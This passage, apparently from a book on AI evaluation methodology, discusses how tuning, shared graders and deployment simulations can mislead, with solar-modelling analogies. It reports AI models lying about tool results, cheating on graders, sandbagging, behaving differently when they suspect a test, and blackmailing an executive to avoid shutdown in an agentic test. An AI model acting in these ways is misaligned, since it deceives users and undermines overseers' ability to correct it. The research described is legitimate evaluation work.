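An outside evaluator may have no control over which tasks are used for tuning and which for reporting. For its preliminary assessment of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) ran only a small number of tests itself and relied mainly on background information and on what Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks. If a developer tunes its settings on the tasks it reports, an evaluator who receives only the scores cannot correct for this.

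### What the held-back tasks have in common with the rest

Even when the tuning and evaluation tasks are kept strictly separate, the evaluation shows only whether the chosen settings work on other tasks of the same kind. The two sets usually have the same author, format and grader, so they also share any faults these introduce.

If a model answers half of all tasks correctly and the grader marks a fifth of its wrong answers as correct, the model will score about 60% on both the tuning set and the evaluation set. The agreement shows that the settings are not overfitted, but both scores are 10 points too high.

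A similar problem may affect SWE-bench Verified, which uses automated tests to grade fixes for software faults. In March 2026 METR reported that the software's maintainers would reject roughly half of the recent AI-written changes that passed those tests. This came to light because the maintainers judged the changes by a different standard. Holding back some of the benchmark's tasks would not have exposed it, because the same sort of automated test would have graded them.

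Tuning can also exploit a pattern found throughout a benchmark. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked strong models to write scaffolds for weaker ones on tasks from four benchmarks about what people believe, want and know about each other. The strong models could refine a scaffold on 195 sample questions, and the researchers then ran it on a test set of 3,900. The best scaffold raised GPT-5.4-mini's average accuracy from 49% to 91%.

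The description is unclear about whether the 195 samples were also among the 3,900 test questions, but any overlap would matter little. The samples equal only 5% of the total, so even if the scaffold got every one of them right, accuracy on the rest would still be about 90.5%. A small tuning set was enough because the improvement was 42 points, while the standard error on 195 questions is at most about 3.6 points.

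The source of the gain matters more. One of the benchmarks, BigToM, generates its stories from templates, and its questions depend on whether a character saw something change. The best scaffolds turned this structure into explicit rules. The rules also work on the held-back BigToM questions, which all have the same structure, but they may help little in a real conversation, which has no template. On the other three benchmarks, Qian and colleagues attribute the gains to a genuine reduction in the reasoning the weaker model had to do. The researchers could not have distinguished these explanations from the scores alone, so they had to examine how the scaffolds worked.

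The company with the customer-service assistant faces the same limit. Its evaluator could split the invented requests into a tuning set and an evaluation set, adjust the settings until the assistant settles 62% of the tuning set, and then get 62% on the evaluation set too. But one person invented all the requests, perhaps with clearer wording and fewer missing details than real customers' requests have, and one grader marked them all. The second 62% therefore shows only that the adjustment carries over to more requests written by the same person and marked by the same grader.

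## Checking a fitted evaluation against deployment

The evaluator who got 62% twice on invented requests still needs to know what the assistant will do with real ones. To find out, the evaluator has to write down a prediction for the next version before its release, then count what that version does. OpenAI ran this kind of check on ChatGPT in 2026.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

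Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model. They picked users' messages at random, cut each conversation off after the chosen message and had a new, unreleased model write the next reply. Because the sample is random, the share of replies containing misbehaviour can serve directly as a forecast of how often the new model will misbehave in use.

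They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven cover content that OpenAI does not allow, such as harassment. Most of the others are forms of deception, including inventing facts and lying about what a tool returned. In one, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking, the model uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. Another language model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded every category, using a separate prompt for each. After the new model's release, the same graders were run on real conversations with it.

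The main forecast was for GPT-5.4 and used conversations with its predecessor, GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues publicly registered their predictions, their scoring rule and a two-week measurement period starting a week after release. They also made forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, whose deployments were already over. The study used about 1.3 million conversations, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4.

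The researchers left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving models. Both the forecasts and the real rates therefore describe only the remaining conversations.

The replay also stops after one reply. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, perhaps because a single reply is enough to show most of these misbehaviours. The customer-service company could not copy the method unchanged, however, because whether the assistant settles a request often depends on what the customer writes next.

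### Predicting the direction of change

OpenAI already compared models before release on a set of difficult conversations taken from real use. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, explains that these "challenging prompts" were built around cases that existing models handled badly, so failure rates on them don't represent ordinary traffic. The rates can still suggest whether a problem will become more or less common. If a new model fails more of the harassment prompts than the old one, harassment will presumably increase after release.

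The challenging prompts cover nine categories, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. In 13 of these, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%). The gap was smaller over all 27 comparisons, with 20 correct for the simulation and 16 for the challenging prompts. Nine of the 13 large changes were in the earlier releases, for which the real rates already existed when the researchers made the forecasts. The other four were in GPT-5.4, and the simulation predicted the direction of all four correctly.

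Three of the six wrong predictions from the challenging prompts concern extremism. All four models passed every extremism prompt, so the prompts could not show which model was worse. This method therefore predicted no change each time, while the real rate moved between 0.1 and 4.6 per 100,000 replies.

Whether a rate will rise or fall is easier to predict than the rate itself, because an error that affects both simulated rates partly cancels when they are compared. For hateful content, the simulated rates were 14.3 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 25.1 for GPT-5.4, while the real rates were 17.8 and 39.0. Both simulated rates were too low, but the simulation correctly predicted an increase.

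### Predicting the rate

The table shows five of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

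Lying about tools tripled, and the forecast was within 5% of the new rate. Calculator hacking also tripled, but the forecast was that it would almost disappear, and the predicted rate was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can currently rely on the method.

Most errors were much smaller. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 for the GPT-5 series. Across 60 forecasts for three models, the correlation between the logarithms of the predicted and real rates was 0.91.

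These figures are less impressive than they look, because some misbehaviours are always far more common than others. A forecast that GPT-5.4 would behave just like GPT-5.2 benefits from the same pattern. Calculated from the published rates for GPT-5.4, its median error is also about 1.5, and its correlation is 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the simulation.

Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat the no-change forecast. They scored each forecast by how surprising it made the real outcome:

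score = −[*q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*)]

Here *p* is the predicted rate and *q* is the real one, and a lower score is better. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The test's p-value was 0.66, meaning that if a coin toss had decided which forecast won each category, with the margins unchanged, the simulation would have done at least this well about two thirds of the time. The result does not support the hypothesis.

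The average depends heavily on the most common misbehaviours, because *q* multiplies the main term. If fabricated facts were excluded, the simulation would have scored better than the no-change forecast. A copying error in that category also set the registered no-change forecast at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the simulation look better than it was. Correcting the error was the main reason the test result rose from 0.20 to 0.66.

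The simulation had a smaller error than the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories where behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. Large changes matter most to someone deciding whether to release a model. But the comparison favours the simulation, because a no-change forecast is by definition wrong by at least that factor in those 11 categories. Also, nobody knows which categories will change that much until after the release.

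In the GPT-5.4 system card, OpenAI used an earlier version of the forecasts to check for serious deterioration, and concluded that very significant increases in misbehaviour were unlikely, especially in the most concerning categories. Calculator hacking and lying about tools then each roughly tripled. These may not be among the categories that concerned OpenAI most, but forecasts that miss increases of this size are a weak safeguard against them.

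### A line through three earlier models

The replay has no parameter fitted to real failure rates. An ordinary test usually needs a conversion because its failure rate differs from the rate in use, sometimes in an unexpected direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests of AI agents than in comparable real situations.

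Williams and colleagues fitted such a conversion to the challenging prompts, and it is the part of their study that most resembles fitting a solar model. For each category, they drew a straight line through the results of earlier models on logarithmic scales:

log(real rate) = α × log(test failure rate) + β

Each line has two free parameters, α and β, fitted by least squares to three points. The points are for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the models listed in Appendix A of the paper.

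A made-up example shows how little a good match then means. Suppose three earlier models failed 2%, 4% and 8% of a test, and their real rates were 10, 15 and 40 per 100,000. The best-fitting line has α = 1, so it predicts the real rate per 100,000 by multiplying the test percentage by about 4.5.

| | Test failure rate | Line gives | Real rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 9.1 | 10 |
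| Model B | 4% | 18.2 | 15 |
| Model C | 8% | 36.3 | 40 |
| New model | 6% | 27.3 | 90 |

The line matches the real rates of all three earlier models to within a factor of about 1.2. The new model fails 6% of the test, which is between two values already seen, and the line predicts a real rate of about 27 for it. If the real rate is 90, the prediction is too low by a factor of 3.3.

The close fit was weak evidence for the line. Given the rates for A and C, model B's real rate could have been anywhere from about 7 to 57, and the best line would still have come within a factor of two of all three. Three points are also too few to estimate the scatter around a line with two parameters. If deviations from the line are normally distributed on the logarithmic scale, the 95% prediction interval for the new model runs from below 1 to above 1,000, and there is about a 15% chance of a miss by a factor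 of 3.3 or more, even if a straight line is the right shape. The evaluator should have reported the prediction interval alongside the predicted 27.

The line fitted to the real data on sexual content slopes downwards, because among the three earlier models, those that failed more of the test prompts produced less disallowed sexual content in use. GPT-5.4 failed more of these prompts than GPT-5.2, so the line predicted that the rate of disallowed content would fall from 88.7 to 53.9 per 100,000. The rate instead rose to 110.2, as the higher failure rate alone would have suggested.

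For non-violent wrongdoing, such as help with fraud, GPT-5.4 failed none of the prompts. The line had to extend well beyond the earlier models' results and predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000, but the real rate was 11.4. For extremism, where the earlier models had failed no prompts either, it predicted 0.1 and the real rate was 4.6.

The choice of prompts may also bias the test. A conversation enters the set because some existing model handled it badly. A later model that is just as likely to misbehave overall may do so in different conversations, and would then look better on the test than it is.

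The simulation's forecasts beat the fitted lines in six of the nine categories. The simulation also had the better average score (*p* = 0.047), but the researchers say this result should not count as confirmation because they had corrected a mistake in the lines after seeing the real rates. The mistake had made the lines look worse, just as the copying error had made the no-change forecast look worse.

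### Separating a poor simulation from changed users

A replay can give the wrong rate because the simulated ChatGPT differs from the real one, or because users have started asking for different things. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, Williams and colleagues separated these causes by running it through the simulation again, this time on conversations from its own deployment. The users' messages came from the right period, so any remaining difference from the real rate had to come mainly from the simulated environment. The difference between the two simulated rates showed the effect of using older conversations.

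Suppose the replay gives 12 cases per 100,000 on old conversations and 10 on new ones, while the real rate is 30. The environment lowers the rate by a factor of 3, and using old conversations raises it by a factor of 1.2. The second error partly offsets the first, so the forecast is too low by a factor of 2.5.

For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mostly from the environment. A perfect environment would have reduced the largest error from a factor of 21 to about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating replies with different software from that used to serve users, and they have since changed this. That is encouraging, because a developer can fix its software more easily than it can predict what users will ask.

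An evaluator can look for environment errors before release by replaying the old model on its own conversations, where the real rates are known. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that this check found "sometimes significant biases" for GPT-5.4, and describes the method as still experimental. OpenAI also suspects that removing personal details from conversations causes the grader to wrongly flag facts as fabricated, possibly more often for one model than for the other. An error that differs between the models would not cancel out in a comparison.

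User behaviour changed too. For a typical category, the real rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although OpenAI was also changing the models' instructions during those weeks. The GPT-5.4 forecasts used conversations from December and January to predict rates in March. Williams and colleagues now think more recent conversations would have been better.

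The environment is hardest to reproduce for coding agents, because their next step depends on files and online services that may have changed since the original conversation. Letting an untested model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead used another language model to simulate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI employees who used Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulator had access to the original run, a copy of the code from that time and a database of past tool responses, as well as read-only access to some services.

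A second model then classified runs as real or simulated. It mistook simulated runs for real ones 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this help, and 49.5% of the time, about chance, when it had all of it. But the researchers had spent eight rounds improving the simulator's prompt to raise this figure, while also strengthening the judging model, so the 49.5% is partly a fitting target. GPT-5.4's simulated rates of misbehaviour on its own past tasks also roughly matched the real ones, which is better evidence because the researchers tuned the prompt for realism and not for those rates.

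OpenAI has continued to use replays for coding agents. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which the new model received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models' results are simulated, so the difference is only a prediction until someone checks it against real use.

### Public conversations as a substitute

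Outside evaluators cannot replay private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests the method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT models in exchange for letting researchers publish their chats. Sheahan and Carroll had five newer OpenAI models write new replies to about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the results with OpenAI's private figures.

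The two sets of rates had a correlation of 0.65 on data that were two to three years old, and about 95% of the predictions were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. Across three models, Williams and colleagues found an average error of a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, they were right 63.9% of the time, which is better than guessing but would often mislead someone choosing between models.

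The WildChat conversations also exposed calculator hacking, a fault that first appeared in GPT-5.1, after people wrote the conversations. GPT-5.1 did it about as often on these conversations as it had in real use.

The method did much worse on behaviour typical of agents. Sheahan and Carroll singled out six such categories, including lying about tools and claiming that unfinished work was done, and report raw errors about 37 times larger for these than for the rest. A factor of 37 cannot be the typical error, because the average across all eight deception categories, which include these six, was a factor of only 3.6. Very rare events can produce enormous ratios, but the method also did significantly worse on the six categories by a measure that allows for small numbers.

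This is probably because WildChat contains few relevant conversations. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. A model has little opportunity to misreport its progress if it isn't given long tasks. The private figures came from ordinary ChatGPT, where agentic tasks are also fairly rare, so the method has not yet been tested in the setting where it seems weakest.

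Outsiders also usually cannot see a model's private reasoning, which the graders use to judge deception. Hiding the reasoning raised the average error in the deception categories from 3.6 to 4.0. The error rose much more in some of these categories, and it roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty.

### What the real conversations tested

The GPT-5.4 forecasts could easily have been wrong, and some were. The test was independent in that real users wrote the messages, the real product produced the replies, and nobody had adjusted the simulation to match the resulting rates. But Williams and colleagues did not make the final forecasts entirely before release, and they measured the simulated and real rates with the same instrument.

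The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. According to the paper, nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the following day, and the update did not change the categories, scoring rule or measurement period. The update improved the average score, though not every forecast. For harassment, OpenAI's system card had given a figure equivalent to about 47 per 100,000, the revised forecast was 36.5, and the real rate was 63.4.

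Readers have to trust that the people who revised the simulation had no impression of how GPT-5.4 was behaving. The forecasts from 6 March don't require that trust, but their results were weaker. They did not beat the no-change forecast (*p* = 0.64), and their advantage over the fitted lines could easily have been chance (*p* = 0.13), even with the uncorrected mistake that handicapped the lines.

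Using the same grader for evaluation and deployment is a more serious limitation. If the grader makes the same error in both, the two rates can agree even though both are wrong. The same problem arises when one grader marks both the tuning set and the evaluation set.

False alarms can make a bad forecast look good. Half of the measured rates for GPT-5.4 were below 20 per 100,000, so even a few false alarms matter. Suppose the grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, which adds about 10 cases per 100,000 to both the simulated and the actual rate. If the true rates are 2 in simulation and 20 in actual use, the forecast is wrong by a factor of 10, but the measured rates are 12 and 30, which differ by a factor of only 2.5.

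OpenAI had checked these graders for earlier system cards, but their scores can still mislead. On the challenging prompts, GPT-5.5 scored noticeably worse than GPT-5.4 on hateful content. OpenAI investigated and found that the poor score came from requests to translate hateful text, and its policies allow such translations. If a grader made the same mistake in a replay and in real conversations, comparing the two rates would not reveal it.

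The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has the same weakness. An automated audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found none, as Williams and colleagues had predicted. Their conclusion depends on the audit being able to notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times among some 700,000 conversations. The evidence for this is that the audit could find calculator hacking in simulated GPT-5.1 conversations, but the researchers already knew about calculator hacking by then, and it was fairly common.

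Changing the grader helps only if the new one makes different mistakes. In a separate comparison of 15 models from four companies, Sheahan and Carroll used an OpenAI model to judge what counted as misbehaviour, and worried that it might be "marking its own homework" by favouring OpenAI's models. A second judge produced almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model. Agreement with a ranking from Petri, a testing tool built by Anthropic, is better evidence. The two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order for the 11 models they shared. This supports the ranking but doesn't show that any of the rates is correct, and Sheahan and Carroll point out that both methods may be picking up a general difference in quality.

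To test the grader, people would have to judge a sample of replies without seeing its verdicts. With fairly little work, they could check the flagged replies to see how many are false alarms. Missed cases are much harder to find. At a true rate of 20 per 100,000, someone would have to read about 5,000 randomly chosen replies to expect one case. Solar physicists were in a better position, because the Sudbury detector could count neutrinos by a second reaction that responded to all three types.

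The customer-service company may have something similar. If its 62% comes from a language model grading whether each request was settled, a forecast that uses the same grader could match it perfectly while both are wrong. But the company can also check without the grader, by counting how often a member of staff had to take over and how many customers came back within a week with the same problem.

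## Faults that a good fit can hide

Like a shared grader, two different mistakes that cancel out within a single evaluation can cause a misleading match. The match looks perfect until someone changes one of the mistakes.

### Two set-ups that both report 60%

Suppose a developer has published a score of 60% on a benchmark, and two evaluators each match it. The first uses the developer's token budget and an accurate grader, and the model solves 60% of the tasks. The second allows a much larger budget, and the model solves 75%. But the second evaluator's grader rejects a fifth of the correct answers, perhaps because they aren't in a particular format, so the measured score is 0.8 × 75% = 60%.

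A second benchmark can expose the problem. Holding back some of the first benchmark's tasks would not, because both set-ups would score about 60% on those too. Suppose the model solves 50% of the second benchmark's tasks with the ordinary budget and 65% with the larger one, and a simple program can mark the answers correctly. The evaluators would then report those same percentages, and if the developer's published score is 50%, only the first set-up still matches.

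The second benchmark needs a different grader. If the faulty grader had marked it too, the second evaluator would have reported 0.8 × 65% = 52%, which cannot be reliably distinguished from 50% with only 500 tasks. Scores on the second benchmark must also depend on the token budget. On a test like HealthBench, where extra tokens soon stop improving scores, the two set-ups would agree under a sound grader and the fault would stay hidden.

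To find out which settings are responsible, an evaluator can go back to the first benchmark and change one feature at a time.

| | Sound grader | Grader that rejects a fifth of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary budget | 60% | 48% |
| Larger budget | 75% | 60% |

Someone who changes the budget and the grader together sees 60% both times and may conclude that neither matters. Changing only the budget adds 15 points with the sound grader and 12 with the faulty one. Because the effect of one setting depends on the other, changing one setting at a time from a single starting point can miss how they interact. Testing every combination is often impractical, since ten settings with two options each make 1,024 combinations, so it is more practical to test the pairs most likely to offset each other.

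Reading the rejected answers takes even less work. In the second set-up, the grader rejects 40 of every 100 answers the model gives, and 15 of those 40 are correct. A person who marks 20 random rejections by hand should find seven or eight correct answers.

The two errors also stop cancelling when the model improves. If the next version solves 80% of the tasks with the ordinary budget and 85% with the larger one, the first evaluator reports 80% and the second reports 68%. The second evaluator can't report more than 80% for any model.

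### Helium that no star could have

Stellar modellers have the same problem with helium and the mixing-length parameter, because an error in one can partly make up for an error in the other. In *Sherlock 'Chrones*, Frankel, Joyce and colleagues (2026) describe a 2012 study that used the Sun's mixing-length parameter for other stars. More than half of its best-fitting models started with less helium than the Big Bang produced, about 25% of ordinary matter by mass. Frankel and colleagues think the most likely cause was the wrong mixing length.

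Those fits were good, but an impossible value showed that they were faulty. The dark-core models of the Sun had no such sign of a fault, because most of them needed only small changes in helium.

A modeller can also hide a fault by constraining the parameter that would reveal it. When Frankel and colleagues fitted their own solar model with helium as a free parameter, they too got less helium than the Big Bang produced. They then used a formula that sets helium to the Big Bang amount plus a multiple of the star's metal content, so the value could no longer fall below that amount. This is a reasonable assumption about how stars form, but whatever made the helium too low may still be affecting the other fitted values.

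### Changing a few sentences in a prompt

Thomson built a tool called Prism, in which AI agents make controlled changes to an existing evaluation and look for flaws in it. In one case, the agents examined a test in which a model handling a company's email learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The test measures how often the model blackmails him, which GPT-4.1 does in about 70% of runs.

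The agents asked whether the model was only following the prompt's encouragement to work independently. They planned to compare three versions of the prompt: the original, one without the encouraging sentences, and a placebo that replaced them with neutral sentences of similar length. Any edit might change a model's behaviour a little, so the placebo helps separate the effect of the encouragement from the effect of editing the prompt at all.

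One of the agents pointed out that if the software failed to find the sentences it was meant to remove, it would run the original prompt twice, and the results would appear to show that the sentences had no effect. The evaluator therefore has to check that the text changed.

In an earlier round without the placebo, an automatic classifier found that the model used the affair as leverage in 85% of runs with the original prompt and 62.5% of runs without the encouraging sentences. But a separate check of 25 runs from each condition found leverage in all 50. The classifier was worse at recognising veiled threats, and direct threats had fallen from 80% to 56% of the checked runs.

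With so few runs, the fall in direct threats could be due to chance. Overall, Thomson concludes that minor changes to the prompt make GPT-4.1 blackmail more indirectly, for example by asking an ally to do it. The test's built-in graders count blackmail only if the model mentions the affair in an email to the executive himself. An evaluator adjusting this prompt could therefore lower the score without making the model less willing to blackmail.

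### When the model suspects a test

Unlike the Sun, a language model can recognise or suspect that it is being tested, and this evaluation awareness may change its behaviour. If so, a fitting target can accurately record what the model does in a test and still be misleading about what it does elsewhere.

In one alignment test by Britain's AISI, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in such an evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Anthropic reported in November that the model voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few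 months.

How often models appear to suspect a test depends heavily on the test. *SayDo* (2026) gave dangerous tasks in a simulator to models that control robots. Where the models' reasoning was visible, they appeared to suspect a test in 19% of episodes with a single exchange and 6% of episodes in which the model acted, saw the result and acted again.

Correcting a model's score for suspicion of being tested requires knowing both how often the model suspects a test and how much that suspicion changes its behaviour. Researchers disagree about the second. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises two experiments in which researchers added or removed statements of suspicion in a model's reasoning. Schoen and colleagues found that this changed how often models took covert actions, while Knecht and colleagues found at most a small effect on the answers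 of open-weight models. Both results may be right, because the experiments used different models and tasks.

In *SayDo*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of those where it did not. This doesn't prove that suspicion made it safer, because an obviously dangerous task may make a model both more careful and more suspicious. In one episode, the model concluded that it was in a simulated test and that refusing might be the correct behaviour, then decided that it was probably expected to pour a liquid, and poured it.

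A more direct experiment adds a cue that the model is being evaluated and changes nothing else. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut and, in some runs, added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The model cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it, compared with 57% and 53% for the previous version, Fable 5.1. The experiment took only a couple of days and covered one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

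Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10% of runs across peralice's wider set of tasks with planted shortcuts, compared with about 30% for the next best model. But it also cheated on an ordinary programming task whose grader had an accidental weakness. peralice tentatively thinks Fable 5.2 exploits weak graders about as much as Claude Opus 5.5 does. If so, a test fitted to Fable 5.2's results on the planted tasks would reproduce a cheating rate that is too low for ordinary work.

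Awareness can also make a model look worse. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model might behave badly because it realises that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. Hsu and Arnesen suggest a different explanation for why the agents they studied did worse in safety tests than in real use. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was testing moved success rates substantially, in one direction when the stated aim was correct and in the other when it was wrong. The gaps between testing and real use were also largest for the models that most often guessed the aim wrongly.

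A fit can carry this error forward in two ways. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks but only 4% of test tasks, because it often suspects that it is being tested. An evaluator who adjusts the settings to match another laboratory's 4% has reproduced the model's reaction to being tested. An evaluator who knows the real rate can instead make the grader stricter until it flags 10% of test tasks, or 2.5 for every true case. If the next version misbehaves just as often in real use but recognises more tests, its true rate in the test might fall to 2%. The same grader would then flag 5%, and the new version would appear to misbehave half as often as the old one.

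Comparing the evaluation with real use can reveal the gap, and replaying real conversations, as OpenAI did, gives the model fewer signs that it is being tested. Sometimes no adjustment is enough. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model voiced suspicion of being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

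### Planting a hidden ability

A model may also perform below its ability in a test. If everyone who tests it gets the same low score, an evaluator who matches that score has only confirmed that the usual methods fail in the same way. Evaluators call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. According to *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a summary of an AISI report by the law firm CMS, models could sometimes sandbag when prompted to, but there was no evidence at the time that they tried to do so spontaneously.

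Researchers can test an elicitation method by hiding a model's ability behind a password, as METR suggested, and trying to recover it without the password. In experiments published in 2025, better prompts recovered the ability on multiple-choice questions. On programming tasks, when the ability was hidden more thoroughly, prompts largely failed, and fine-tuning (further training) recovered much more.

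Evaluators can check their methods on a model with an ability deliberately hidden behind a password, because they know what the model can do. Suppose it solves 50% of a set of tasks with the password and 10% without it. If the evaluators' usual prompts and tools raise the score without the password to 45%, those methods have recovered 35 of the 40 hidden percentage points. If they raise it only to 15%, a low score from an ordinary model tested the same way is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

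Fine-tuning needs its own control, because it can teach a model a new ability as well as reveal one it already had. The evaluator can give the same training to a similar model that never had the ability. If that model improves as much as the locked model, the training probably taught the skill. If it barely improves while the locked model's score jumps to 45%, the locked model probably already had the ability.

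However, a method that works on a planted ability may not work on a real one. The researchers know that they hid something, roughly what it was and how they hid it, while a model that underperforms for its own reasons may do it differently. In a harder check, the testers aren't told which models are hiding something. AISI used a contest of this kind, called an auditing game, to evaluate ten methods of detecting sandbagging, and published the results in December 2025.

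### Looking inside the model

If a model's behaviour is misleading, its internal workings may provide separate evidence. As a language model processes text, it computes lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can record the activations for texts labelled as tests or as real use, then look for a pattern that separates the two groups. A probe is a small program that looks for this pattern in the activations for new texts. Steering means adding the pattern to the activations, or subtracting it from them, while the model runs to see whether its behaviour changes.

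*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. Because they had created the difference themselves, they knew the correct result. An evaluator could use the same technique on an ordinary model to estimate how much awareness of being tested affects a score, but only with access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often lack.

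Evidence that these methods work beyond planted cases is less consistent. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites work by Abdelnabi and Salem in which the size and direction of steering's effect on safety-related behaviour depended on the model. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) points to experiments in which three things varied partly independently: whether a model detects a test, whether it changes its behaviour as a result, and whether it has an internal pattern that researchers can steer. In the password experiments, steering also recovered little of the hidden ability.

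A probe is also fitted to data, so the earlier questions about fitting apply to it. If the test texts used to build it were tidier than the real ones, the probe may have learned to detect tidiness. It would still score well on held-back texts from the same two collections, but it might give any tidy request a high awareness score, whether or not the model suspected a test.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* uses a model trained to produce a marker when it has unspoken awareness of being tested. The marker gives researchers a known answer for each prompt, which they otherwise lack, to compare with other measurements. This is a much better check than sorting texts into tests and real use, since a model may miss some tests and suspect that some real requests are tests. But the training may also change how the model represents suspicion, so a probe that works on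 this model still needs checking on others.

Helioseismology is indirect too, but physicists understand how sound travels through gas well enough to calculate what a change in frequency means. Researchers have no comparable theory for interpreting a pattern of activations.

### Using the Sun's value for other stars

A fitted value can work well where it was fitted and fail elsewhere. Astronomers know the Sun's mass, radius, age and composition better than those of any other star, so they routinely use the mixing-length parameter fitted to the Sun for other stars.

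Even for the Sun, the value depends on the program and the modelling choices, just as a good token budget depends on the scaffold. *Stellar Evolution Models and Asteroseismic Predictions for Red Giants* (2026) gives a solar value of 1.72 for its set-up, while a widely used program's default is 2.0. According to the paper, using the default unchecked would have shifted the temperatures of its model stars. Frankel and colleagues got 1.73 with one treatment of the Sun's atmosphere and 1.99 with another.

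Frankel and colleagues then tested how well a single value works for other stars, using NGC 6791, a cluster about 8.3 billion years old and roughly twice as rich in iron as the Sun. Its stars formed at about the same time from similar material, but the heavier ones have evolved further. Some are red giants, which have exhausted the hydrogen in their cores and swollen. The researchers computed models with 16 values of the parameter, from 1.0 to 2.5 in steps of 0.1, and looked for the value that best matched the stars at different stages of evolution.

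The best value was 1.90 (1.10 times the solar value) for stars on their way to becoming giants and 1.70 (0.98 times) for the brightest giant used. That is a fall of about 11%, although the paper's text gives 18%, and it spans only two steps between neighbouring models. In M92, an older cluster with very little metal, the best value fell by one step, from 2.10 to 2.00. The evidence is therefore modest, but the trend persisted when the researchers changed how they treated the stars' atmospheres, and three-dimensional simulations of convection show a similar trend.

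Other studies also find that the mixing length varies, but they disagree on how. Zhang, Li and Bi (2026), in *Probing Red Giant Interiors with g-Dominated Mixed Modes II*, found values of about 2.0 for two metal-rich giants and 2.16 to 2.18 for two metal-poor ones. They call the difference tentative, and some earlier work found the opposite. *Probing Red Giant Interiors with G-Dominated Mixed Modes I* (2026) also points out that the mass and metal content assumed for a giant can partly compensate for a different mixing length. *Classical Cases of Non-solar Mixing Length in Low Mass Stars* (2026) concludes that astronomers need to move beyond a fixed solar value but have not agreed on what should replace it.

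The solar value is still good enough for some purposes. The parameter strongly affects a giant's predicted temperature, but when Frankel and colleagues compared mass with surface gravity, the masses from all 16 values differed by less than the measurement error for any single star. *Asteroseismically Inferred Ages of 132,000 Red Giants with TESS* (2025) keeps the solar value because earlier studies found that changing it adds little bias to the properties of giants when their oscillations have been measured.

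Refitting the parameter to the new stars doesn't make the rest of the model right either. In *Modeling APOKASC-3 red giants*, Cao and Pinsonneault (2025) fitted the mixing length to red giants, then tested their models on other features. One was the red giant bump, a stage at which a brightening giant briefly dims. The real stars reach it when their surface gravity is about 40% higher than the models predict, which suggests that material mixes more deeply than in the models. The carbon and nitrogen at the stars' surfaces suggest less mixing than in the models, though this second discrepancy may be measurement error.

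### Using old settings and scores for a new model

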